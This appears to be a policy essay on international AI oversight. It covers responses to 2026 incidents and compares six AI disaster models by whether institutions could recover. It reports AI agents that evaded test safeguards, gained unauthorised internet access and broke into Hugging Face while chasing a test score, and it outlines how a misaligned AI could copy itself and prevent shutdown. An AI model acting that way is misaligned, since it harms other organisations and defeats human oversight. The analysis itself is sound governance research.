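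In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed a White House safety accord. Its measures are voluntary, with no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), citing Reuters.

OpenAI went further in its November proposal for limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. In an essay on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, called on developers to agree on common measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring had to improve before they crossed each new threshold. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then proposed basing the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They warned that even a system built as its makers intended could be hard to control if its abilities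 went far beyond human understanding.

This is the only company plan that would stop a developer from building something, and it could take effect without a disaster. Its weak point is measurement. OpenAI suggests using other tests alongside perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies could compare scores only if they used the same text. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary writing. Nobody outside the companies would yet have the authority to enforce a threshold, so a developer that expected to win the race could ignore it.

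New national laws have been slower to appear. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), though he has also said that people need to watch the technology carefully. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and asked how many more warnings lawmakers would need before acting.

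Governments already have power over the companies in their own countries. According to TechCentral, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model about a month before Hassabis published his plan showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. Some campaigners therefore regard talk of a world agency as a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks the European Union and the United States could make developers liable now under European law and existing laws against hacking, and that prison sentences or fines in the billions would soon change their behaviour.

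Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wants every country to license advanced systems, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Exclusion from a large market is a real threat, and a government can make it without a treaty. But it has much less effect on a system that a company uses only for its own research, or on a developer whose customers are elsewhere.

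### Calls for an international agency

On 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories mention recent AI systems that got around test safeguards and broke into real-world systems. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask members of the United Nations (UN) to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain thresholds.

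The original list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, though press reports often gave the number of countries as 22. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb has the same preference but left the form open because some people have reservations about the UN. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek account of the initiative, adds that the organisers decided not to ask for a slowdown and hoped the United States and China would join later. The call is a request to begin thinking about the kind of body that incremental strengthening would start with. It is not binding,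 does not create an agency, and does not set thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

The Security Council, the one UN organ that can bind every state, discussed AI the same week. On 22 September, in New York, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand."

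Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, was the only speaker at the meeting from outside industry and government. A former OECD official wrote in IPS Journal that the meeting left open who would be in charge if something went wrong. Many members had said that the Security Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The Council could in principle give inspectors sweeping powers, as it did in Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China, which would be among the states inspectors most needed to visit, can each veto that.

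About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made a more specific proposal in an open letter on 13 October. They called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can hack, and to keep a register of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. Until such a body exists, they said, developers should initially keep these systems disconnected from outside networks and accept independent oversight. Disconnecting them would directly address what happened in July, since OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face without a connection.

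In November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together in Paris and by video. Their declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), is the first text of the period that governments and leading developers signed together. The Dutch government's version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries and nine companies. The countries were France, Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and five from the September list, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

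Some of the Paris commitments are stronger than anything in the September call. Developers promise to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and the Hugging Face attack began during an internal test. The signatories want to share early signs of serious harm as well as news of accidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. If OpenAI's staff had reported the unauthorised internet access of late May to anyone outside the company, others would have had about six weeks' notice before the intrusion.

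On other points the language became weaker. The September signatories wanted mandatory testing, but in Paris developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The proposal for an international institution was reduced to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The French announcement also gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The language probably weakened because the companies and the new governments would not sign anything stricter, though the organisers may also have had little time to settle details.

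### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed neither text, but they made their own arrangement. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two countries' statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Both governments planned another exchange in November.

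Bessent explained the channel's purpose on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. They also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, such as one country mistaking an attack on its computers by a runaway AI system in the other for an act of war. Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

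Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not describe them, so it is weak evidence of a new commitment. Bessent later told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

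The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who thought farm trade was a much easier subject for the two governments than AI or chips. They planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

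An incident channel is useful, but it does not let either country inspect the other's laboratories or stop a dangerous project. It is closer to the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl than to nuclear inspection, and so far it is less definite than that treaty.

### How the conditions look for AI

No international body had gained any binding power as a result of the 2026 incidents by the end of November. The table compares these incidents with the earlier crises. Its judgements are rough, especially those about Fukushima and AI.

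| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in pieces |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Mostly |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Yes | Little |
| Aligned interests | Little need seen | Enough | No | No | Partly |
| Ready solutions | Domestic ones | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly |
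| International result | Voluntary safety reviews | Two treaties in five months | Non-binding plan | Treaty without direct enforcement | Pledges and a planned two-country channel |

The Hugging Face attack was easier to attribute than The Option Space had expected. The newsletter predicted that people would struggle to tell whether a model's behaviour, its developer or a malicious user was responsible for an AI accident, but OpenAI identified its own models as the source and published a detailed account within weeks. People still argued over whether bad security or bad training was to blame, but nobody seriously disputed whose system had done it. The attribution depended on records that OpenAI owned and could have withheld.

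The harm was much less likely to lead to a treaty. One American company's models broke into another American company, and nobody reported deaths or injuries. From abroad, this resembled Three Mile Island, another alarming failure that the United States could fix with its own laws. The theft of records from Mexican government agencies did cross a border, but human attackers directed it.

An AI equivalent of the IAEA in 1986 would need experts who understand the technology, lawyers who can draft a treaty, and members that include all the main rivals. The UN panel and the national testing institutes have much of the expertise, and the Security Council includes the rivals, but no single institution combines the two. The former OECD official in IPS Journal argues that AI also lacks comparable national regulators. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members do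 roughly the same job in their own countries, whereas only a few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

Aligned interests are the hardest condition to judge. The largest developers now ask for common rules, somewhat like DuPont when it came to support limits on CFCs, but DuPont had a substitute to sell. An AI company that accepts a limit gives up part of its main product and has to trust its competitors to do the same. The US and Chinese governments both want to hear about a runaway system before it reaches them, but they have no similar reason to let foreign inspectors see how far ahead or behind they are.

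Engineers already know how to isolate an AI system from the internet during a test, and governments could set up an incident register with existing technology. But there is no agreed standard for when a system becomes too dangerous to build, or proven way to check a rival's compliance. A crisis tomorrow might therefore produce a reporting treaty fairly quickly, while an agreement to limit development would have to wait until that standard and a way to check compliance had been developed.

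### A fast start or empty pledges?

The start was quick by historical standards. Leaders from 20 countries were discussing a new institution two months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas WHO members took about two years after COVID-19 appeared to agree to create a treaty. France, Britain and Japan had not signed the September call, but they signed a joint text seven weeks later. Britain plans to raise AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. The official in IPS Journal recalls that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and argues that governments should decide what an AI body needs to do before giving it the staff and money. Four months is too soon to call the effort a failure, since the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole.

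The direction is less encouraging. The two most important countries had still not joined any multilateral text, and between September and November the demand for testing became a qualified promise. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff at the leading AI companies, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). A month before that deadline, governments had published no such agreement.

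Not all of the activity resulted from the incidents, either. Hassabis was already promoting his standards body, and Støre said that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from people at AI companies. The intrusion made these ideas more urgent, but some version of them would probably have appeared anyway. The incidents may therefore have contributed less to the pledges of 2026 than the timing suggests.

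The aftermath of Three Mile Island is a more hopeful comparison, because measures that looked feeble in 1980 proved to be valuable preparation for the response to Chernobyl. INPO was a private body that the industry paid for, much like the planned Standards Authority, and its methods became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl. The voluntary guidelines that IAEA experts wrote after the American accident became the drafts for the treaties of 1986. The Paris declaration or the scientists' proposed register could be valuable in the same way.

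But those measures spread and became binding only after a second, much worse accident seven years later. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects something similar with military AI. He told VOA that mistakes would keep killing people until a catastrophic error forced everyone to reconsider, and that governments should work through the dangerous scenarios before then.

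## Which kinds of AI disaster leave a chance to strengthen institutions afterwards?

No AI incident of 2026 came close to disabling a government, so officials had time to argue about how to respond. A much worse disaster might not leave them that time, depending on how AI caused the harm. Ministers could still meet and write new rules after a long blackout, as they did after Chernobyl, but after an AI-assisted coup the plotters might write the rules.

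A risk model describes how AI would cause a disaster, including the steps, speed and warning signs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names four sources of catastrophe: failure to control powerful AI, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime makes itself permanent. Misuse includes both infrastructure attacks and pandemics, which would unfold very differently from each other. Separating those two and adding a slow loss of human influence gives six models.

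In each model, the chance of strengthening institutions after a crisis depends on whether governments would survive the first event, whether people would recognise its cause, including the part AI played, how long they would have before something worse happened, and whether they could undo the damage. Most of these assessments are judgements, because nothing on this scale has happened yet.

### Death tolls and recovery

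A disaster's death toll is a poor guide to whether institutions could learn from it. For example, it may be possible to recover from a terrible pandemic but not from a seizure of power that kills nobody.

RAND, an American research organisation, studied in 2025 whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

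They concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. The team could not rule out extinction from a pandemic, or from the deliberate production of gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

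To cause extinction, an AI system would need four things: that goal, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer's team judged that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. They also thought somebody might build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

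These results are reassuring about extinction but provide much less evidence about recovery. The team set aside the collapse of society because they were interested only in the death of every human. Eight hundred thousand scattered survivors would probably have no working governments and few laboratories or records to help them find out what had happened, and they would certainly have no international body to strengthen.

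The Existential Risk Observatory objected to RAND's study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that once people have lost control to an AI system, they will probably never regain it. The system could then take a very long time to carry out any plan it liked. If so, the chance to correct the mistake ends when people lose control, which might be long before many of them die. This could be true even if RAND is right about how hard it is to kill everyone quickly.

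### Failures of infrastructure and finance

If power companies, banks and hospitals come to rely on AI for routine decisions, a shared fault or a deliberate attack could disable some of those systems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect each other, to describe what could happen next. When one power station fails, others take on its load and may fail in turn. In financial markets, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses. AI adds a further danger, because one system's mistaken output may be another's input, and the error can grow as it passes between them.

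AI may also make deliberate attacks more damaging. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) thinks publicly known cyber operations have mostly failed to achieve the large strategic effects people expected mainly because there were too few human experts, a shortage that AI will relieve. The modest harm from past attacks is therefore not a safe guide to the harm from future ones.

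Governments would almost certainly survive the first serious failure of this type. A long blackout could kill many people, especially in hospitals and in places that lost clean water, but most officials could still do their jobs. They might respond as they did to the blackout of August 2003, when about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because a software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. Investigators from both countries traced the causes, and in 2005 Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards to replace voluntary ones.

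Finding the cause would be harder after an attack than after an accident. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to attribute the attack properly before they could shape an international response. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could identify its own models from its records, but an attacker would have no reason to share its records.

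Attackers who kept a working method could strike again within days. But defenders can also move quickly and do not need a treaty to start, and people can eventually undo most of the damage by replacing equipment and restoring accounts from backups. Of the six models, this one is the most favourable to incremental strengthening, because the harm would be obvious, expensive and repairable.

That judgement depends on some places escaping the damage and being able to help the others. Repair crews and spare transformers usually come from regions that still have power. If the same AI fault or attack shut down grids on several continents at once, there might be too few of either, and an outage that any country could have handled if it were the only one hit might last for months.

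### Pandemics

In the biological model, AI gives a person or small group help that previously only trained specialists could provide. They use it to create a dangerous pathogen, which they release deliberately or by accident. The disease spreads before health authorities understand it. Kasirzadeh imagines this happening in private laboratories with little expertise.

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that a designed pandemic could probably kill almost everyone, but that some communities would isolate themselves and an attacker would have to reach them too. A less extreme pandemic seems much more likely. If a disease infected half the world and killed 5% of the people it infected, about 200 million people would die, but 97.5% of humanity would still be alive and most governments would probably keep working.

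People might never learn that AI contributed to a disaster. Governments still disagree about where the COVID-19 virus came from. Even if they had agreed that it came from a laboratory, they would have needed further evidence to show that a particular tool had helped the people working there. If the people responsible for a disaster used a commercial AI service, the company might have a record of their questions, but if they ran a freely available model on their own computer, there might be no record outside their possession.

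Whether people know that AI caused a crisis affects which institutions would gain from it. A pandemic of unknown origin would give governments a reason to spend more on the World Health Organization and disease surveillance, and perhaps to inspect laboratories. They would have no particular reason to give an AI body new powers, even if restricting AI might have prevented the outbreak. People could learn a great deal from such a pandemic without addressing its cause.

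The time before a worse outbreak is hard to estimate. Natural pandemics usually arrive years apart, but someone who has made one pathogen might make another, and others might copy a successful attack. WHO members took more than three years to negotiate their pandemic agreement after deciding to write one. No one can fully withdraw a dangerous method after it has spread, or recall every downloaded copy of a model.

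This model leaves room for incremental strengthening, though less than a blackout does. States would probably survive and want to act, but they might spend several years strengthening the wrong institution while the danger continued.

### Military escalation

Rival armed forces have reasons to give AI more of their work, such as detecting attacks and advising commanders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a country relying on people for its defence may fear losing to one that gives more power to AI. As both countries' armed forces act faster, their leaders have less time to check the AI systems' output. One side's systems might then misidentify a fault, an exercise or a cyberattack as the start of a war. The other side would see it preparing to respond and begin its own preparations.

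What governments could do afterwards depends on how far the fighting escalates. A clash that killed a few thousand people would leave governments in place, badly frightened and with a strong motive to agree on limits. Although RAND found that humanity would probably survive a nuclear war, such a war would probably destroy the capitals of the countries that any AI agreement most needs as members.

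The Second World War did leave a chance to build international institutions, and fifty countries signed the UN Charter in June 1945, before the war had ended. But several of the main victors had intact governments, and the United States' cities and industry were unharmed. A large nuclear war between the leading AI powers might leave no country in that position.

Secrecy would make it difficult to learn from smaller incidents. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. The public did not hear about the incident until the 1990s. An AI system could produce a similar alarm today, and the armed forces concerned would probably keep it secret. By contrast, both governments in the Cuban missile crisis knew how close they had come to war, and set up their hotline the following year.

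In the other models so far, a worse disaster would probably come weeks or months after the first. Here a small clash could become an all-out war in hours, too quickly for anyone to reform an institution. A crisis could therefore strengthen institutions only if it was a near miss or a limited conflict that stopped, and if the people with the authority to negotiate found out what had gone wrong.

### Seizure of power by a small group

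Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed in three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Kulveit and colleagues explain why AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. They are writing about the automation of government in general, but their reasoning also applies to coups.

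A government cannot do too much harm to the people it recruits soldiers and police from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Every past dictatorship has had this weakness, because even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and police, a small group that controlled them would need far fewer willing helpers. The same systems could watch the population closely enough to predict protests and break them up before they grew.

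The other constraint on governments is their need for taxes. States that rely on oil revenue instead tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to rely on AI profits. A group that seized power in such a country could ignore a general strike, because it would not depend on the strikers' work.

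Almost everyone might live through a seizure of power, and if there were soldiers or armed robots in the streets, they would know at once what had happened. If the plotters kept the courts and elections running but controlled their results, people might not be sure for years. Dictatorships have often ended when people rebelled, the ruler's allies fell out, or another country defeated the regime in war. After either kind of takeover, AI would make rebellion harder and reduce the number of allies a ruler needs, but it would not by itself remove foreign rivals.

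The rest of the world might be able to recover from a coup in a country with little AI of its own, and other governments could treat it as a warning. Recovery might not be possible if the coup happened in the country with the most capable AI, especially if the group that seized power used its lead to dominate other countries. Even in the milder case, the new rulers would probably keep their country's seat in an international body, and under consensus rules they could block any reform aimed at them.

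A failed coup could be an unusually effective warning. It would have identifiable culprits, and many of the politicians deciding how to respond would have been its intended victims. But they might react by putting military and police AI more firmly under the current leader's control, which would protect the government from the same plotters but make it easier for the leader to stage a coup.

### Takeover by AI systems

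An AI takeover would begin with a system whose developers had given it unintended goals and either did not notice or could not correct them. The system would gain access to computers, money and people to act for it, and would copy itself to places its developers did not control. At some point it would be able to prevent people from shutting it down. After that, what happened would depend on its goals, and people's wishes would matter only if those goals happened to include them.

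A permanent takeover may be easier to bring about than extinction. A system trying to rule could keep people alive to run the power stations, so it would not need the last of the four abilities on RAND's list, managing without human support. It would also not need the goal of killing everyone. The study's conclusion that extinction would be very hard to bring about is therefore only limited evidence that a permanent takeover would be too.

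People would survive an attempt they caught early, and might learn a good deal from it. A rogue system that is still inside one company's data centre is mainly that company's problem, and somebody may be able to cut the power. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents within days, but those agents were after a test score and were not trying to make themselves impossible to remove. A hostile system that had already spread around the world would be much harder to stop.

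Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers that worse situation. He looked at three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect:

- High-altitude nuclear explosions could create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Nobody knows how well this would work, because shielding varies so much. It would also harm the power grids people depend on, and other countries might respond with nuclear weapons of their own.
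- An internet shutdown could make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. But the internet has so many alternative connections that the shutdown would probably be incomplete, and it would disrupt essential services.
- Specialised AI tools could compete with the rogue system for computing power, or hunt down its copies and delete them. These tools do not exist yet, they might fail against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of them as well.

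Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so he puts the most weight on preventing the situation from arising. He assumed that a response would have to be very quick, which ruled out anything that required governments to begin a long process of coordination during the crisis. If governments had planned beforehand, other options might be available, including coordinated local and national action by many countries.

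Vermeer's analysis is preliminary, and he left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network, that might stop a smaller outbreak. Even so, it suggests that governments would struggle to build the necessary institutions after a takeover attempt had begun. In his scenario, the five months that governments took after Chernobyl would be far too long.

A successful AI takeover would be irreversible almost by definition, since the system could stop people from reversing it. Strengthening institutions incrementally would therefore depend on whether weaker systems failed visibly first, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about. Even if they did, a fast takeoff would leave governments little time to act on the warnings.

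### One blow or many

An AI takeover is the standard example of what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. That event need not be especially large, and a healthier society would have survived it.

She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants run much of daily life. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into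 American and Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of fabricated news have left them with no source they all trust, so they cannot agree on what is happening or whom to follow. Seemingly minor errors in other AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

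The trigger is the sort of infrastructure attack that most countries could survive today, but it hits a society that has become less resilient. That decline could be hard to notice, because surviving an attack in one year is weak evidence of being able to survive it later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society starts with 100 units of resilience, AI-related harms destroy eight units a year, and people restore five. A major attack would destroy 40 units. In year 15 the society has 55 left and would survive the attack. From year 20 it has 40 or fewer, and the same attack would destroy it.

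Many crises would occur along the way, and some would lead to reform. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk shows partial recoveries on a path that keeps getting worse. Each reform would tend to address the latest crisis. Bank regulators would fix the banks and energy ministries would fix the grid, but nobody would be responsible for the combined effect. In the arithmetic above, raising repairs from five units a year to eight would stop the decline, but nobody could tell from a single crisis that repairs were three units short.

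Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the world also recovered from that disruption, and its connections helped researchers share data and countries trade vaccines. Her scenario makes a good case that a series of survivable harms could become unrecoverable, but it is a thought experiment without probabilities and doesn't show that this is likely.

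### Gradual loss of human influence

Kasirzadeh's society eventually collapses visibly, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline in which the economy might grow throughout. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. About 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend.

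If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers. Companies would have less reason to make what households want, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. AI systems would write more of the books, films and news, and would increasingly choose which of them people saw. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power, because each company or ministry replaces people when AI does the job better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind.

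Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever but have little say over the economy or the state. In the more severe one, they cannot meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first could lead to the second, and the usual measures of progress would give little warning because national income could rise throughout.

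*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar causal chain from mass automation to people who can't afford what they need to live. It classes this as an unintentional risk that arises from many AI systems together, with no single system or defining event to blame. An inspector who tested each system before release might find that all of them did exactly what their users asked. Most of the protection would have to come after release, from how societies use AI and provide for their members.

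When AI causes job losses and factory closures, international institutions don't grow stronger in response, even though nobody is killed and no government falls. No single event brings ministers together, as Chernobyl brought them to Vienna. Losing a job seems a personal misfortune and a factory closure a local one, rather than part of a threat to civilisation, and people can always find other explanations for both.

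By the time the pattern is obvious, the people who want to reverse it may have lost the means to do so. Strikes work only if employers need the workers, voting works only if elected politicians still make the real decisions, and an uprising can succeed only if the security forces might hesitate to suppress it. Some remedies could make matters worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be better off but would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

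A simple model shows how people can lose the power to reform institutions before they want reform enough to achieve it. Let h be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. The model assumes that the pressure for reform equals h, because people react to what they have lost, and that their ability to carry it out equals the influence they have left, 1 − h. The force behind reform is the product of the two, h(1 − h), which peaks at 0.25 when people have lost half their influence. A reform that needs a force of 0.3 therefore never happens.

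Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. underestimate how much people will want to act at the beginning. He complains that societies in their scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that almost every feedback makes things worse. Real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They also act on expectations. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound.

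He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. In the model above, fear of future losses would add to the pressure for reform. If it added 0.25 from the start, the force would be (h + 0.25)(1 − h). It would exceed 0.3, making reform possible, from when people had lost about 7% of their influence until they had lost about 68%.

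Jedlička is a little unfair to both works. Citizens do resist surveillance in Kasirzadeh's account, and governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate. But both works give resistance little chance of succeeding, and Jedlička is right that this is an assumption. He does not claim that conflict would turn out well. A mass movement against AI could produce the missing crisis while people still had the power to use it to strengthen institutions, or it could end in repression that took that power away sooner.

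Regular measurement could also prompt governments to act when there is no crisis, much as scheduled scientific reviews led to tighter limits under the Montreal Protocol. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Researchers do not yet know at what level any of these would become dangerous, and without an agreed level governments could keep putting off a response. Governments would also find it much harder to agree that an economy was serving people badly than that the ozone layer was thinning.

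### How the six models compare

Governments cannot choose which of these disasters comes first, and the powers they grant after one may be of little use against another. The treaties that followed Chernobyl, for example, did not strengthen weapons inspection. A large blackout might lead to good rules for AI in power grids without changing those for military AI. One kind of disaster can also trigger another, as when a country mistakes a runaway AI system's cyberattack for an act of war. A disaster that looks recoverable by itself might therefore lead to an unrecoverable one.

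The table groups kinds of AI disaster by whether a serious first one would leave governments a realistic chance to strengthen international institutions. Pandemics are the most doubtful entry in the first group, and AI takeover could easily belong in the last.

| Risk model | Does it permit incremental strengthening? | Main reason | Assumption that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of infrastructure and finance | Yes | Governments survive and people can repair the damage | Some regions escape and can help the rest. If earlier harms had weakened every region, one attack might be unrecoverable. |
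| AI-assisted pandemics | Yes, though perhaps in the wrong institution | Most states would probably keep working | The disease leaves functioning governments. If it does not, only earlier and smaller outbreaks could help. |
| Military escalation | Only if warnings come first | A small clash could become an all-out war within hours | Leaders cannot reliably stop a war once it starts. If they can, a limited war would itself permit reform. |
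| Seizure of power by a small group | Only if warnings come first | The new rulers could block reform | The group can hold off its foreign rivals. If it cannot, other countries could still respond after a successful coup. |
| Takeover by AI systems | Only if warnings come first | People could not reverse a successful takeover | Some AI systems act before they are able to win. If all of them wait, there will be no useful warning. |
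| Gradual loss of human influence | No | No event prompts reform, and reformers lose their leverage | People react only to losses they have already suffered. If they act on forecasts or measurements, they could strengthen institutions without a crisis. |

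## What powers would have to exist before the first disaster?

To prevent an AI takeover, a coup or an accidental war, an international body would need the right powers before the first one began. Suppose a developer is training a system that could escape human control. To stop it in time, somebody has to know that the project exists, get inside the data centre, recognise the danger, order a halt, and enforce the order if the developer's government refuses. All five steps have to work. Governments could build some of these powers within weeks of a warning, but others would take years.

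### Finding the computers

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, so large projects are easier to find than most software projects. The most detailed plan for finding them is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft measures clusters (groups of linked chips) against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

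Scher and colleagues expect governments to find and start monitoring every cluster equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s on the first day of their draft agreement. Clusters above 1,000 would follow by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters covered, with just over 16 chips, would take about two years. The biggest sites use so much electricity that satellites can see their power lines and substations. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could sit in an ordinary office, so officials would have to trace them through sales records and interviews.

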